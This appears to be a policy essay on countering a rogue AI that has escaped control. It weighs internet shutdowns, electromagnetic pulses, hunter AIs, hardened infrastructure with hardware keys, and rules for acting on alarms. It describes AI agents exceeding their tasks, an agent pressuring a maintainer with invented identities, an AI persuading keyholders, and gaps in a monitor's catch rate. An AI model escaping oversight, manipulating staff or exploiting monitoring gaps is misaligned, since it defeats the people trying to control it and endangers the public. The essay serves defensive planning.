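Governments have disconnected their own countries from the internet, but nobody has shut down the whole internet. In January 2011, during mass protests, Egypt's government ordered internet providers to disconnect, and about nine in ten Egyptian networks disappeared from the internet in under an hour. A provider that served the stock exchange stayed online for a few more days, and some people got round the shutdown by dialling foreign providers over the telephone. The government restored service after five days. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, estimated the direct cost at $90 million or more.

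Iran's internet shutdown in November 2019 took about a day to complete and lasted about a week. Domestic services such as banking mostly kept working on a national network that the government had built over several years. That network made the shutdown easier for the country to bear, but a rogue AI inside Iran could have kept spreading on it.

These cases show that a government can switch off routing quickly when it has power over all the important providers, but no government has that power worldwide. The Egyptian and Iranian governments also had an easier task, because they mainly needed to make the internet too inconvenient for crowds of protesters, while a single surviving link could be enough for an AI.

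Physical damage is most effective at disconnecting places served by few cables. Suspected sabotage has disrupted service on islands around Taiwan and in the Arctic, according to Vox. Disconnection may therefore be more useful for protecting a place the AI has not reached than for trapping the AI everywhere else. Vermeer notes that the US might be able to isolate itself by having American Tier 1 providers withdraw their routes. This would help only if the AI was not already in the US, and officials could rarely be sure it wasn't.

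Accidents give some idea of what else would stop working. In 2021, a routing error took Facebook offline for about six hours, partly because it also disabled the tools engineers would have used to fix it. Ortutay (2026) recalls in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* that a faulty update from a cybersecurity company in 2024 grounded flights, knocked out some financial companies and disrupted hospitals. The update affected less than 1% of Windows computers, and the internet itself kept working.

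The world economy produces over $300 billion a day. If a worldwide shutdown reduced that by a tenth, it would cost more than $30 billion a day, not counting deaths in hospitals or from failed emergency calls. Ortutay reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that a network of AI bots could cause billions of dollars in damage. An attack of that size would not justify a worldwide shutdown. The shutdown would be the smaller harm only if the attack threatened many lives or losses hundreds of times larger.

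### AI that hunts AI

Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than an electromagnetic pulse or an internet shutdown, though they are the most speculative of the three. He describes two kinds, one that uses up the computing power a rogue AI needs and one that removes the AI itself.

"Digital vermin", an idea from his RAND colleague Edward Geist, would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up processing power on useless calculations. They would need to break into computers and keep changing their own code so that the rogue AI could not remove them. In the earlier growth model, vermin would reduce the number of machines available to the AI. If they filled 90% of the million machines in that example, the number of remaining AI copies would fall from 500,000 to 50,000. But the machines belong to hospitals, banks and other organisations, which would lose the same computing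 power.

Vermeer would ideally include a kill switch to remove the vermin afterwards, but he treats it as optional, partly because the rogue AI might find and use it. Something similar happened to the WannaCry malware in 2017, when a security researcher largely stopped it from spreading by registering a web address he had found in its code.

A kill switch might also fail if billions of copies of the vermin keep rewriting themselves, because some may lose the switch by chance. The shutdown command would then remove all the others and leave those copies free to multiply, much as an antibiotic leaves resistant bacteria behind.

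The other kind of tool, "hunter/killer AI", would follow the rogue AI from machine to machine and delete it. It would have to be capable enough to defeat an adaptable opponent and still remain under human control. Vermeer suspects that these two requirements may be incompatible, because restrictions that keep a hunter safe could also make it lose. However, a hunter could run on whole data centres while the rogue AI ran on whatever machines it could steal, and that advantage might make up for the restrictions.

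An early attempt at the idea, the Welchia worm of August 2003, had mixed results. It deleted Blaster, a harmful worm that used the same flaw in Windows, and tried to install Microsoft's fix. Its author had programmed it to delete itself in 2004, but before then it searched for new machines so aggressively that it clogged networks and disrupted Air Canada's check-in. Welchia could not learn or plan, so it was far easier to predict than a hunter/killer AI would be.

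Guan and colleagues demonstrated the ability to spread in 2026 with a worm that devised a different attack for each machine, as both of Vermeer's tools would need to do. Evidence on control is less encouraging. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July went far outside their task. They had been trained for persistence and were running without the usual filters, as a hunter might be. OpenAI found that ordinary product safeguards greatly reduced such behaviour, which suggests that a hunter could be restrained, but nobody has shown that a restrained hunter would still defeat its target.

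Automated defence has made fast progress on a different problem, finding and fixing flaws in software. In the 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI systems searched 54 million lines of code and found 86% and fixed 68% of the flaws that the organisers had planted. Each task took 45 minutes and cost $152 on average. CodeMender, an agent that Google introduced in October 2025, contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in its first six months. These systems could read the code they were fixing and had no opponent. They could help fix the flaws that a rogue AI uses to spread, but they do not show that one AI can remove another from a machine.

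Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to analyse its break-in is closer to what a hunter would do, although the intruders had already lost access. A hunter might also attack the rogue AI's reasoning by planting instructions in the text it reads. This is hard with an unknown model in a brief encounter, but if the rogue AI ran on a model with public weights, defenders could practise on their own copy first. The self-copying tests of 2026 all used models with public weights.

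A safer hunter AI would arrive through normal software updates, on machines whose owners had agreed to it. It would not need to break in or copy itself, so people could stop it by withdrawing the update. It would miss machines that get no updates, but it seems the most promising version to develop first because a mistake would be much easier to reverse.

Tools that spread by themselves would also cross borders. US courts have authorised the FBI to delete malware from American computers, but they have no such authority over computers in China. Chinese officials would find American software breaking into their networks and deleting things, and might not believe that it was hunting an AI. Past cyberattacks suggest that China would probably not go to war over it. NotPetya, malware that the US and its allies attributed to Russia, caused billions of dollars in damage around the world in 2017, and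 no country treated it as a reason for war. The danger would be much greater if such a tool got into systems connected with nuclear weapons during a crisis, when officials might take it for preparation for a first strike.

### Using the measures together

Vermeer recommends treating the options as layers of one defence, because a rogue AI might find a way round any single measure. In his example, responders first release AI tools to remove the rogue AI, then shut down the internet to limit its spread, and use an electromagnetic pulse only as a last resort.

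These measures interfere with each other. Hunter AIs need the network to reach new machines and receive instructions, so an internet shutdown would restrict them as well as the rogue AI. An electromagnetic pulse would damage the data centres that give the hunters their advantage, and the power and communications systems needed to repair the internet. Vermeer suggests that a pulse might be most relevant when the rogue AI also controls physical machines, but he gives shielded robots as an example of something that could survive one.

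The order in which to use these measures is also open to question. Gruetzemacher thinks hunting tools are better suited to removing an AI that responders have already contained. If the AI's copies double every two days, responders who wait a week for the hunters to succeed will have about 11 times as many copies to contain. Shutting down parts of the network first would slow that growth, but responders would have to install the hunters before the shutdown or deliver them by hand. The best compromise may be to disconnect one region at a time, send the hunters in through a few links that people can monitor closely, and reconnect each region once it seems free of the AI.

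That would take cooperation, which Vermeer's analysis deliberately excludes by considering only what the US could do quickly and alone. This partly explains his first conclusion, that existing tools may not work against an AI that has already spread worldwide, so researchers need to look for others. His second is that planning with other countries and companies before a crisis would make more options available, including rapid local and national responses that do less damage. For example, root server operators could agree in advance on what evidence would justify a shutdown, and nuclear powers could agree on how to warn each other. His third is that preventing such a crisis is imperative, since there may be no effective response.

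### The arguments for and against studying them

Vermeer told Vox that he considers an AI catastrophe on the scale of extinction unlikely, but that losing control of an AI is likely enough to prepare for. According to Ortutay, Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months. Axios reported the same month that researchers don't yet know whether humans can stop a system designed to evade them. Under the pressure of such an emergency, officials might choose a dramatic measure simply because they had heard of it. It would be very useful for them to know beforehand that shutting down DNS would probably do more harm to people than to the AI.

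Lawson (2026) takes the opposite view of such planning in *The Day After 2*, a response to reports that AI companies are rehearsing for the aftermath of a major attack. He argues that US cybersecurity policy has followed the same failed script for thirty years, in which catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic and only a disaster will make Washington act. He adds that journalists then treat serious people's worry as evidence that the threat is real.

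Vermeer's paper doesn't fit that script well, because Vermeer mostly finds that the dramatic measures don't work. But Vermeer assumes the scenario instead of arguing that it is likely, so the paper isn't evidence of the danger. Attention to worldwide measures could also draw effort away from simpler problems. The computer scientist Vishal Misra told Ortutay that the agents in the summer's incidents did what they had been trained to do and that the sandboxes' security was "extremely lax". Fixing sandboxes is cheaper than any of these measures and would help against a much wider range of incidents.

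Preparation could also provoke other countries. If the US designed warheads to produce a pulse against a rogue AI, Russia and China would see weapons that could cripple their own infrastructure and wonder whether the AI was a pretext. US intelligence that Russia was developing a nuclear device for space caused alarm in Washington, and American preparations would probably cause similar alarm in Moscow. Secret plans would look worse if discovered. Publishing them would tell a rogue AI what to prepare for, though Vox points out that the AI would probably work out the options anyway.

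These objections apply much more to building the measures than to studying them. Estimating how many warheads a pulse would take threatens nobody, and it gives governments good reasons not to build the weapon. Testing hunting tools on isolated networks also seems worthwhile, since the same work could improve ordinary malware removal. The nuclear powers could agree on how to tell each other that an AI, and not a government, is behind an attack. They would need such an agreement even if nobody used a pulse, because they could mistake a rogue AI's attack for a government's.

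## Making infrastructure and institutions harder to attack

An emergency shutdown of power or networks to stop a rogue AI could hurt people as badly as the AI would. Preparation can reduce the harm from a shutdown, and can also keep an AI from reaching a position where nobody could regain control. Gruetzemacher calls both kinds of preparation resilience but treats them as separate aims.

*Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), warns that AI is rapidly becoming core to how US critical infrastructure works, and that adoption is outrunning the ability to guard against the risks. A power company that relies on AI to balance its grid gives attackers another way in and has a strong reason not to switch the AI off.

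### Keeping control recoverable and shutdowns bearable

Gruetzemacher's first aim is to prevent incidents that people could not recover from. He wants experts to assume that an AI has already escaped and to list everything that must stay true for people to regain control. Engineers would then build infrastructure so that those conditions hold however capable the AI becomes.

One of his conditions is that all large-scale power generation and distribution keeps a human-controlled physical emergency shut-off that a cyberattack alone cannot bypass. Restarting the power would take two people, each with physical proof of identity. The restart rule is as important as the shut-off, because an AI that could turn the power back on would only need to wait until the staff had left.

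He also suggests monitoring any equipment that could make engineered pathogens, since many scenarios of AI catastrophe depend on such pathogens. This would hinder terrorists too, though he expects the politics of regulation to be harder than the engineering. He warns lawmakers not to design any of these measures with only human attackers in mind. For example, a rule that works because burglars fear prison might do nothing against an AI.

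The second aim is to make shutdowns less harmful. Gruetzemacher thinks food is the easiest place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a disaster that destroys crops or infrastructure. He says no state has acted on that research. Some countries do have ordinary reserves that would help. Switzerland, for instance, requires companies to stock important medicines and several months' supply of staple foods. Gruetzemacher also lists medical supply chains and energy, including natural gas for cold places in winter.

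These reserves would reduce the damage a shutdown does, making it easier to justify. Under the test suggested earlier, halving the damage makes a shutdown worthwhile at half the probability of success. Officials could then act sooner and on weaker evidence, but they would also shut things down by mistake more often, so legal limits on shutdown powers would become more important.

Some kinds of resilience would also help a rogue AI. Backup generators keep hospital patients alive during a power cut, but they also keep data centres running, including any that host the AI. Governments would have to favour backup supplies for services people can't live without, and make sure someone can physically switch off the other supplies.

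Reserves would also make the threat of a shutdown more credible, which could help deter rogue systems, as Gruetzemacher hopes. However, he notes that a system expecting its developer to replace it soon might take large risks. Such a system has little to lose by failing, so any deterrent effect is best treated as an added benefit.

### Defences based on mathematics and physics

The engineering half of Gruetzemacher's plan draws on work at RAND. In the 2025 report *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater hypothesise that even an artificial superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, could not escape the limits set by computation, information theory and physics. Defences built on those limits might therefore hold.

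Security engineers already build systems from primitives, which are building blocks such as ciphers, and combine them through protocols, the rules for using them together. They also follow practices that keep the result usable for people, and they use a threat model to specify what the attacker can do. Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose treating superintelligence as an unusually demanding threat model.

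In their example, Alice sends Bob a message that an AI called AIvan wants to read. As AIvan gradually becomes more capable, from finding stored keys to inventing new physics, Alice and Bob add protection. They take their keys offline, shield their equipment from radio signals, and adopt ciphers designed to resist quantum computers. Finally, they use a one-time pad, a list of truly random numbers as long as the message.

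A one-time pad works by simple addition. Number the letters from 0 to 25, and let m be a letter of the message and k the matching random number. The encrypted letter is then:

c = (m + k) mod 26

"Mod 26" means that the count goes back to 0 after 25. Suppose AIvan intercepts the letters XQJB. One set of random numbers would decode them as STOP, another as OPEN, and exactly one set exists for every other four-letter message. Since all the sets are equally likely, even a cleverer AIvan could learn only the message's length from the intercepted letters.

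Most ciphers offer a weaker guarantee. A typical key is 128 bits long, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. A machine that made a billion billion guesses a second would take around 11 trillion years to try them all. But that assumes there is no shortcut, and an AI very good at mathematics might find one. Defences based on information theory are therefore safer against a superintelligence than those based on hard calculations. They are also less convenient, because Alice has to get the whole pad to Bob beforehand by a route AIvan can't watch.

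Vermeer and Heitzenrater want each layer of defence to make the attacker use more time, computing power or energy and to raise the chance of detection, though they don't promise perfect protection. The easiest way to get past a strong cipher is often through a person who knows the secret, but they argue that an AI could not count on persuading that person. The person might refuse and report the attempt.

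### A hardware key for a water plant

An AI that has taken over the computer network of a city's water treatment plant might try to raise the dose of a chemical to a poisonous level. The plant's owners can guard against this by fitting the dosing pump with a small separate controller that blocks any dose outside the safe range unless two employees approve it with hardware keys. These are USB-stick-sized devices that each store a secret number in a chip.

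1. The controller receives the order and creates a random number that it has never used before.
2. It sends the number and the requested dose to both keys.
3. Each key shows the dose on its own small screen, and the employee presses a button to approve it.
4. The chip uses its secret to calculate a digital signature for that number and that dose.
5. The controller checks both signatures and changes the dose only if they are valid and arrive within two minutes.

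The AI can't practically guess the secret, reuse an old signature (the number changes every time), or press a button from inside the network. The separate screen prevents a subtler attack, in which the AI shows the employees a harmless dose on the plant's computers while sending a lethal one to their keys for approval.

The controller also has to be the only way to change the dose. If the pump has a maintenance port connected to the network, the AI can change the dose through that port without the keys. The keys add almost no work for the staff, because the controller handles doses within the safe range without them. Requiring human approval for every action would make the facility safer but much slower, and its managers would soon want to remove the requirement.

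### Persuasion, flaws and overlooked routes

The AI can still try to talk the employees into pressing the buttons. In informal experiments that began in 2002, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI confined to a box and used only typed messages to try to persuade a volunteer to let it out. He succeeded in three of five experiments. Generous and colleagues cite a more recent and controversial Swiss study in which AI changed strongly held opinions about 15% of the time, far more often than people did.

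Neither result shows how a trained employee would respond to a request to poison a city. In July, AISI's agent used several invented identities to press an open-source maintainer, who refused. But many employees would approve a dose if they believed a false story about contamination.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater suggest requiring several people to act together, or splitting a secret between them. Suppose each attempt by the AI to persuade one person has a chance s of succeeding, and each failed attempt has a chance r of leading to a report that stops the attack. The probability that the AI succeeds before anyone stops it is s ÷ (s + (1 − s)r), or about 53% if s and r are both 10%.

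| People who must approve | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance of success before a report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 53% |
| 2 | 1% | 9% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1% |

Most of the protection comes from the reports, since without them the AI could keep trying until it succeeded. The figures also depend on each person deciding independently, so it would help to choose people who work in different places and get their information from different sources.

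An AI could also attack many plants at once. If each plant has two keyholders and an attempt on one plant has a 1% chance of success, an AI that tried once at each of 300 plants would have a 95% chance of succeeding at one or more of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). A city therefore needs some protection that doesn't depend on the keys, such as a tank too small to hold a dangerous amount of the chemical.

Flaws in the equipment are harder to eliminate. In 2017, researchers found that a widely used security chip generated weak keys, which let an attacker calculate the secret key from public information. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 760,000 identity cards. The mathematics of the signatures was sound, but the chip's maker had taken a shortcut in choosing the prime numbers used to make the keys. One-time pads have also failed in practice. Soviet agencies reused some pages in the 1940s,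 which allowed American codebreakers to read some of their messages.

Disconnecting a facility from the internet does not guarantee its safety either. The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site that had no internet connection, probably after somebody carried it in on a USB drive. A safeguard that people have already beaten is unlikely to stop a superintelligence. But Stuxnet took a large effort and relied on a human carrier, which fits Vermeer and Heitzenrater's claim that such barriers slow the attacker and force it to use less certain methods.

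Engineers can remove some flaws by proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. In 2009, researchers finished such a proof for seL4, the core of a small operating system, after years of work. With AI that writes computer-checked proofs, this should take much less work. But a proof can't cover what the specification leaves out, such as a maintenance port on a pump.

The hardest objection to answer is that defenders may overlook some routes to catastrophe. If there were 200 routes and experts found and closed 95% of them, ten would remain, and the AI would need only one. Food, water, vehicles and weapons are all possible routes, and an AI might also invent a technology that nobody had thought to guard against. Gruetzemacher expects the list of conditions to need constant revision. He also accepts that many of these measures may achieve little unless countries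 adopt them worldwide.

Closing the easy routes of attack is still useful if the others take longer or require more help from people. It is more useful against a moderately capable AI, which might not be able to manage any other route, than against a superintelligence, which might have several. The work also has to finish in time, and replacing the controls in a country's power stations and water plants would take years.

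### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

Software flaws are the best-measured part of this contest. According to *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026), AI systems have been finding flaws faster than companies and governments can fix them since Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April. The number of flaws publicly disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, an average of about 315 a day and more than double the total for 2025.

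Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in a single monthly release in July, and Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to install fixes for flaws that Mythos had found. Hendrix and Faler also describe a week in November when outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the US aviation regulator and the National Security Agency. The outages suggested that the rush to install fixes was breaking systems.

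A disclosed flaw is often good news for defenders, because someone who wants it fixed has found it. Poireault (2026) reported in July, in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, that attackers had used only about 1% of the flaws AI had discovered. A researcher at the security company VulnCheck concluded that AI was, for the time being, helping people find flaws more than exploit them. This evidence favours defenders, but it leaves out attacks that nobody noticed and flaws that attackers found and kept secret.

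By the end of September, AI was also affecting how attackers worked. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing the pace of vulnerability discovery and exploitation, and the types of flaws people were finding.

Software developers traditionally keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready, but the fix itself can reveal the flaw. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can now turn public clues into working attacks, which makes this secrecy less effective in open-source projects. If so, developers would have to write and release fixes faster.

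*Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses cases where developers fixed a flaw in the version they were working on but not in a version they had already released, so the fix never reached users of the released version. These missing fixes used to be very hard to find and are now very easy to find, which helps both developers who want to add them and attackers who want to exploit the flaws.

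Suppose attackers need 20 days to build an attack after a fix appears, and a company takes 30 days to install the fix. The company is exposed for ten days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the company is exposed for 29 days. It would have to install fixes within 11 days to bring its exposure back to ten. AI can write the fix quickly, but the company still has to test it, and may have to stop a production line to install it.

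In the long run, AI could help defenders remove flaws faster than programmers add new ones. But AI also writes a lot of new code. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026), based on a Linux Foundation report, warns that AI coding tools are increasing security debt (the backlog of unfixed weaknesses) and the work of keeping software components up to date.

The balance therefore seems to depend on how quickly fixes reach each machine. Phones and web browsers update themselves, so their users may end up safer. Power stations, hospital equipment and cheap household devices get fixes late or never, and a rogue AI looking for somewhere to run or something to disrupt could concentrate on those. The 2026 figures mostly describe human attackers using AI. A capable rogue AI might also use flaws that no defender had found.

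### Adapting the rest of society

Installing fixes faster is one way to adapt to AI that already exists. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) made an early general case for adaptation, which it distinguishes from measures that change which AI systems companies build and who can use them.

They mainly argue that controlling the technology gets harder as it becomes cheaper. Training GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing time in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3. A government that wanted to prevent every dangerous system from being built would have to monitor more and more developers, eventually perhaps including individuals.

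Bernardi and colleagues trace harm from AI through development, diffusion, use, initial harm and wider impact. Society can avoid the harmful use, defend against the initial harm or remedy its effects. They illustrate these responses with the case of terrorists using AI to attack infrastructure, and most of the measures they give as examples would also help against a rogue AI.

| Type of measure | Bernardi and colleagues' examples | Value against a rogue AI |
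| --- | --- | --- |
| Avoid: make the attack harder or less attractive | Prosecute attackers across borders; detect intruders early | Prosecution does nothing to the AI, but early detection still helps |
| Defend: stop the attack from succeeding | Use AI to find and fix flaws; share information about threats | Helps if fixes arrive in time |
| Remedy: limit the effects | Backup power for hospitals; drills for restarting the grid; compensation | Helps just as much, including after a deliberate shutdown |

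Some proposals also address a slow loss of control, in which institutions hand over decisions to AI because doing so seems more efficient. Governments could restrict automation in high-stakes roles until the systems have proved trustworthy, and require human approval for the most serious decisions. If an AI decision-maker in a critical role turned out to be harmful, an agency could remove its powers, much as competition authorities overrule companies. This would be far easier while some people could still do the job without AI.

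Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as society's capacity to keep adapting by repeatedly identifying risks, choosing responses, putting them in place and measuring whether they work. They admit that this can be slow, since societies took decades to act against smoking after they understood its dangers. A rogue AI that copied itself every few days would leave no time to go through this cycle during an incident, so society would have to learn from earlier, milder ones.

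Jackson uses the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" to explain why such incidents should be expected. The theory holds that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and leave little slack for correcting errors. AI agents add speed and complexity to systems that already fit this description. In a survey Jackson cites, only one in five companies adopting AI had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. If Perrow was right, organisations need more than extra safety devices. They would also need spare capacity and time to notice mistakes, as a hospital has if it can work on paper for two days.

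By late 2026, resilience had attracted prominent support. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call it the most neglected part of managing AI risk and say it must become central. They favour many defences, with alignment as only one of them. Resilience may not stay underfunded. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience".

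Kapoor and colleagues also argue that the speed of human and organisational change, more than progress in AI, will limit how fast AI transforms society. If so, the same limit applies to how fast society can become resilient. A water company that takes five years to adopt a useful AI tool may take as long to replace its pump controllers. A rogue AI wouldn't have to wait for budget or committee approval, so slow institutions could delay the defence more than the attack. This makes Kapoor and colleagues' call for institutional reform more urgent.

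### Whether defence can work at all

Some people think none of this could stop an AI much more capable than humans. The essay *The Problem* argues that AI with human-level generality would probably lead quickly to superintelligence, which would substantially surpass people in every capacity, including economic, scientific and military ones. Its example is the board game Go, where AI went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. Defenders might not even understand how such an AI was attacking them.

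If a superintelligence would be unmanageable, the policy that follows is to prevent anyone from building one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes halting dangerous advances in AI worldwide until development can continue safely, while keeping today's safe uses. Gruetzemacher thinks the belief that a superintelligence would be unmanageable is why so few researchers have studied how to respond to one.

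*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) rejects the picture of AI behind this argument. It objects to treating AI like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent, and compares it to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools. The comparison has limits. Unlike electricity, AI agents can look for ways out of the systems that contain them, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did. Even someone who accepts that AI may become superintelligent can doubt that it would win every contest.

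The game of Go provides evidence for both sides. In 2023, an amateur named Kellin Pelrine beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, in 14 of 15 games by using a weakness that another computer program had helped to find. KataGo's superior overall skill had not protected it from a strategy that a good human player would have noticed. But researchers could play KataGo as often as they liked to find the weakness, while defenders might get only one chance against a rogue superintelligence.

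Go also has fixed rules, while an AI in the real world may find moves that nobody knew were possible. Vermeer and Heitzenrater are in effect trying to impose some rules that no player can break. They can do this convincingly for a message encrypted with a one-time pad. Protecting a whole society is much harder, because each protected message or pump is one of millions of targets, most of which must stay easy for people to use.

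Physical work also takes time. An AI trying to survive without people would need to secure factories, repairs and fuel despite people's efforts to stop it. Shut-offs and robot authorisations could give responders weeks or months if superintelligence can't greatly shorten that process, but might give them only hours if it can, perhaps through new manufacturing technology. Nobody can test this directly, and it may be the most important disagreement between the two sides.

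Alternatively, perhaps only AI of similar ability could stop a superintelligence, as Bengio's plan for defensive AIs assumes. Physical and mathematical barriers would then mainly help to delay an attack and protect the defensive AIs' hardware. They could also constrain the defensive AIs if those went rogue.

The case for prevention is strongest against treating hardening as a reason to build superintelligence sooner, and much weaker against hardening itself. An international halt might fail or come too late to recall models that people have already copied, whereas hardened infrastructure works the same way no matter who built or stole the AI. Many systems well short of superintelligence could also do great damage. Two keyholders and a separate controller might be enough to stop those systems, and the same equipment would keep out ordinary criminals in the meantime.

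## How a countermeasure can be evaluated

Hardware keys, decoys, kill switches and hunter AIs compete for the same money and the same few specialists. To choose among them, a government or company needs to know how well each one works and how much harm it does when somebody uses it by mistake.

### What to measure

| Measure | What to record |
| --- | --- |
| Time | Hours from the first harmful act to an alert, from the alert to a correct diagnosis, and from the diagnosis to a complete halt |
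| Share of cases caught | Attacks stopped, out of all attacks tried |
| False alarms | Alarms per day when nothing is wrong, and the hours people spend on them |
| Collateral harm | Deaths, money and lost services, until everything works again |
| Informed opponent | The same results against an attacker that knows the plan |
| Danger from the measure | How likely it is to go wrong or fall into the wrong hands, and the harm if it does |

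The three times need separate entries because different measures shorten each one. In July, AISI stopped its tests within an hour of the alert, but its agents had already been acting against outsiders for up to three days. The slowest cases also matter more than the typical one. If nine responses take an hour and a tenth takes 11 days, the median is an hour, but in those 11 days a system that copies itself could spread too far for the tenth team to contain.

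An average catch rate can be just as misleading. Axios reports Anthropic's catch rate for its monitoring of Claude Opus 4.6 as 50%. That figure seems to count a simulated attack as caught if the monitoring detected it at least once in ten trials. Of the 40 attacks, the monitoring caught eight every time, 20 never, and the other 12 between one and nine times each. The chance of catching a randomly chosen attack on a single try was therefore between 23% and 47%. An attacker that knew which 20 were never caught would use one of those.

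It helps to have skilled people look for gaps in a countermeasure before an AI does. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which have since been fixed.

Collateral harm continues until recovery is complete, so recovery should be fast. Gruetzemacher would also judge it by whether people can still change course afterwards. By that standard, a shutdown would have failed if the power came back but one company or ministry kept permanent control of the networks.

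Some measures are also dangerous in themselves, such as a hunter AI with few restrictions.

### When to act on an alarm

Let p be the chance that an alarm is true, H the harm if nobody acts on a true alarm, e the share of that harm that acting would prevent, and C the cost of acting. In the earlier test for a shutdown, p was the chance that the shutdown would prevent the loss. Here p is only the chance that the alarm is true, and e separately measures how effective the response is.

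If responders do nothing, the expected loss is pH. If they act, they pay C whether or not the alarm is true, and still expect to lose p(1 − e)H. Acting is better when:

C + p(1 − e)H < pH

This simplifies to:

p × e × H > C

Suppose acting averts half the harm (e = 0.5), H is 100 and C is 1. Then p must exceed 1 ÷ (0.5 × 100), or 2%. The table shows how the threshold changes with the cost of acting.

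| Cost of acting (C) | Act if the chance that the alarm is true exceeds |
| --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 20% |
| 60 | Never worth it, because acting averts at most 50 |

In the example of ten rogue agents among ten million, a flag from a single check was correct about 0.1% of the time. Accuracy that low would justify only the least burdensome response in the table.

Responders who act at a threshold of 2% will be wrong up to 49 times in 50. This can still be the right policy, but after a dozen unnecessary shutdowns the public may refuse to accept another. C should therefore include how much a false alarm reduces people's willingness to cooperate next time.

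C should also include the danger from the measure itself. If a hunter AI has a 0.5% chance of going rogue and doing harm of 100, that adds 0.5 to C. With the other figures unchanged, the threshold rises from 2% to 3%.

Responders can also investigate first, but e usually falls while they do. If an alarm has a 10% chance of being true, acting at once gains 4 on average (0.1 × 0.5 × 100 − 1). If a day's investigation would settle the matter, responders would incur C only when the alarm was real, and the average gain would be 0.1 × (100e − 1). This is more than 4 only if e is still above 0.41. If the delay reduced the share of harm averted from 50% to 40%, acting at once would be better.

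OpenAI's 30-minute rule fits this reasoning, because pausing an internal activity usually does little harm and waiting for a long investigation could do much more. According to The Next Web (2026), OpenAI's engineers are also building automated shutdowns. These would be faster, but nobody would check the alarm first, so they are best kept for actions that are easy to reverse.

### When the harm is unlimited or unknown

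If H is infinite, as some people would say of human extinction, then p × e × H exceeds any finite cost, however small p is. Responders would have to shut everything down at every alarm, even one that was almost certainly false, so anyone who could describe a frightening enough threat could force a shutdown.

The measure might also cause an unlimited harm. An electromagnetic pulse could start a nuclear war, and the rule gives no answer when both sides are infinite. Comparing the two chances of extinction makes more sense. If q is the chance that the measure itself causes extinction, acting reduces the overall chance of extinction only if p × e is greater than q. With p at 10% and e at 0.5, q must be below 5%.

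That comparison leaves out ordinary harms, such as deaths in hospitals during a shutdown. Officials would have to decide how many such deaths they would accept to reduce the chance of extinction by one percentage point. No test can settle that ethical question, and it would be better to debate it before an emergency.

When H is finite but unknown, officials can calculate how large it must be for acting to be worthwhile. If p is 5%, e is 0.5 and C is 1, H must be above 40. Officials then need to judge only whether the harm would be more than 40 times the cost of acting, which is easier than estimating the harm exactly.

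Averaging over several possible values of the harm, H, is of limited help because an unlikely value can account for most of the average. If there is a 90% chance that H is 10 and a 10% chance that it is 1,000, the average is 109, and 100 of that comes from the less likely value, which usually has the least evidence behind it.

In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio distinguishes "unlikely" from "uncertain". He argues that if a scenario is broadly plausible but its details are unclear, the right response is to work out the details rather than dismiss the scenario. This is a good reason to study extreme cases, but it doesn't give a value for H.

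### Bengio's chain of probabilities

The rule for acting applies to one alarm. To judge whether a countermeasure is worth developing at all, it helps to know how much it would reduce the total risk. Bengio's FAQ invites experts to estimate the probabilities of four statements, each of which assumes no relevant change in regulation:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI, meaning one that outperforms humans at a vast array of tasks, at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
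- B: if A is true, someone will deliberately give such an AI a goal that would be catastrophic if it succeeded.
- C: if A is true, someone will instruct such an AI in ways that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: if A is true and B or C happens, existing defences will be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

The letters are only labels, so C here has nothing to do with the cost of acting. The total risk is:

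P(A) × (1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))) × (1 − P(D))

If B and C are independent, the middle part is the chance that at least one of them happens. For example, if P(C) is 60% and the other three probabilities are 50%, the middle part is 80% and the total risk is 20% (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5).

Countermeasures mainly affect the last term. If a countermeasure stopped half the catastrophes that would get past existing defences, it would halve the total risk to 10%. But a countermeasure can increase the earlier terms. Suppose a programme to build defensive AIs stops a quarter of those catastrophes, but its methods leak. More companies can then build a superhuman AI, and more of them make a mistake.

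| | P(A) | Chance of B or C | 1 − P(D) | Total risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No new countermeasure | 50% | 80% | 50% | 20% |
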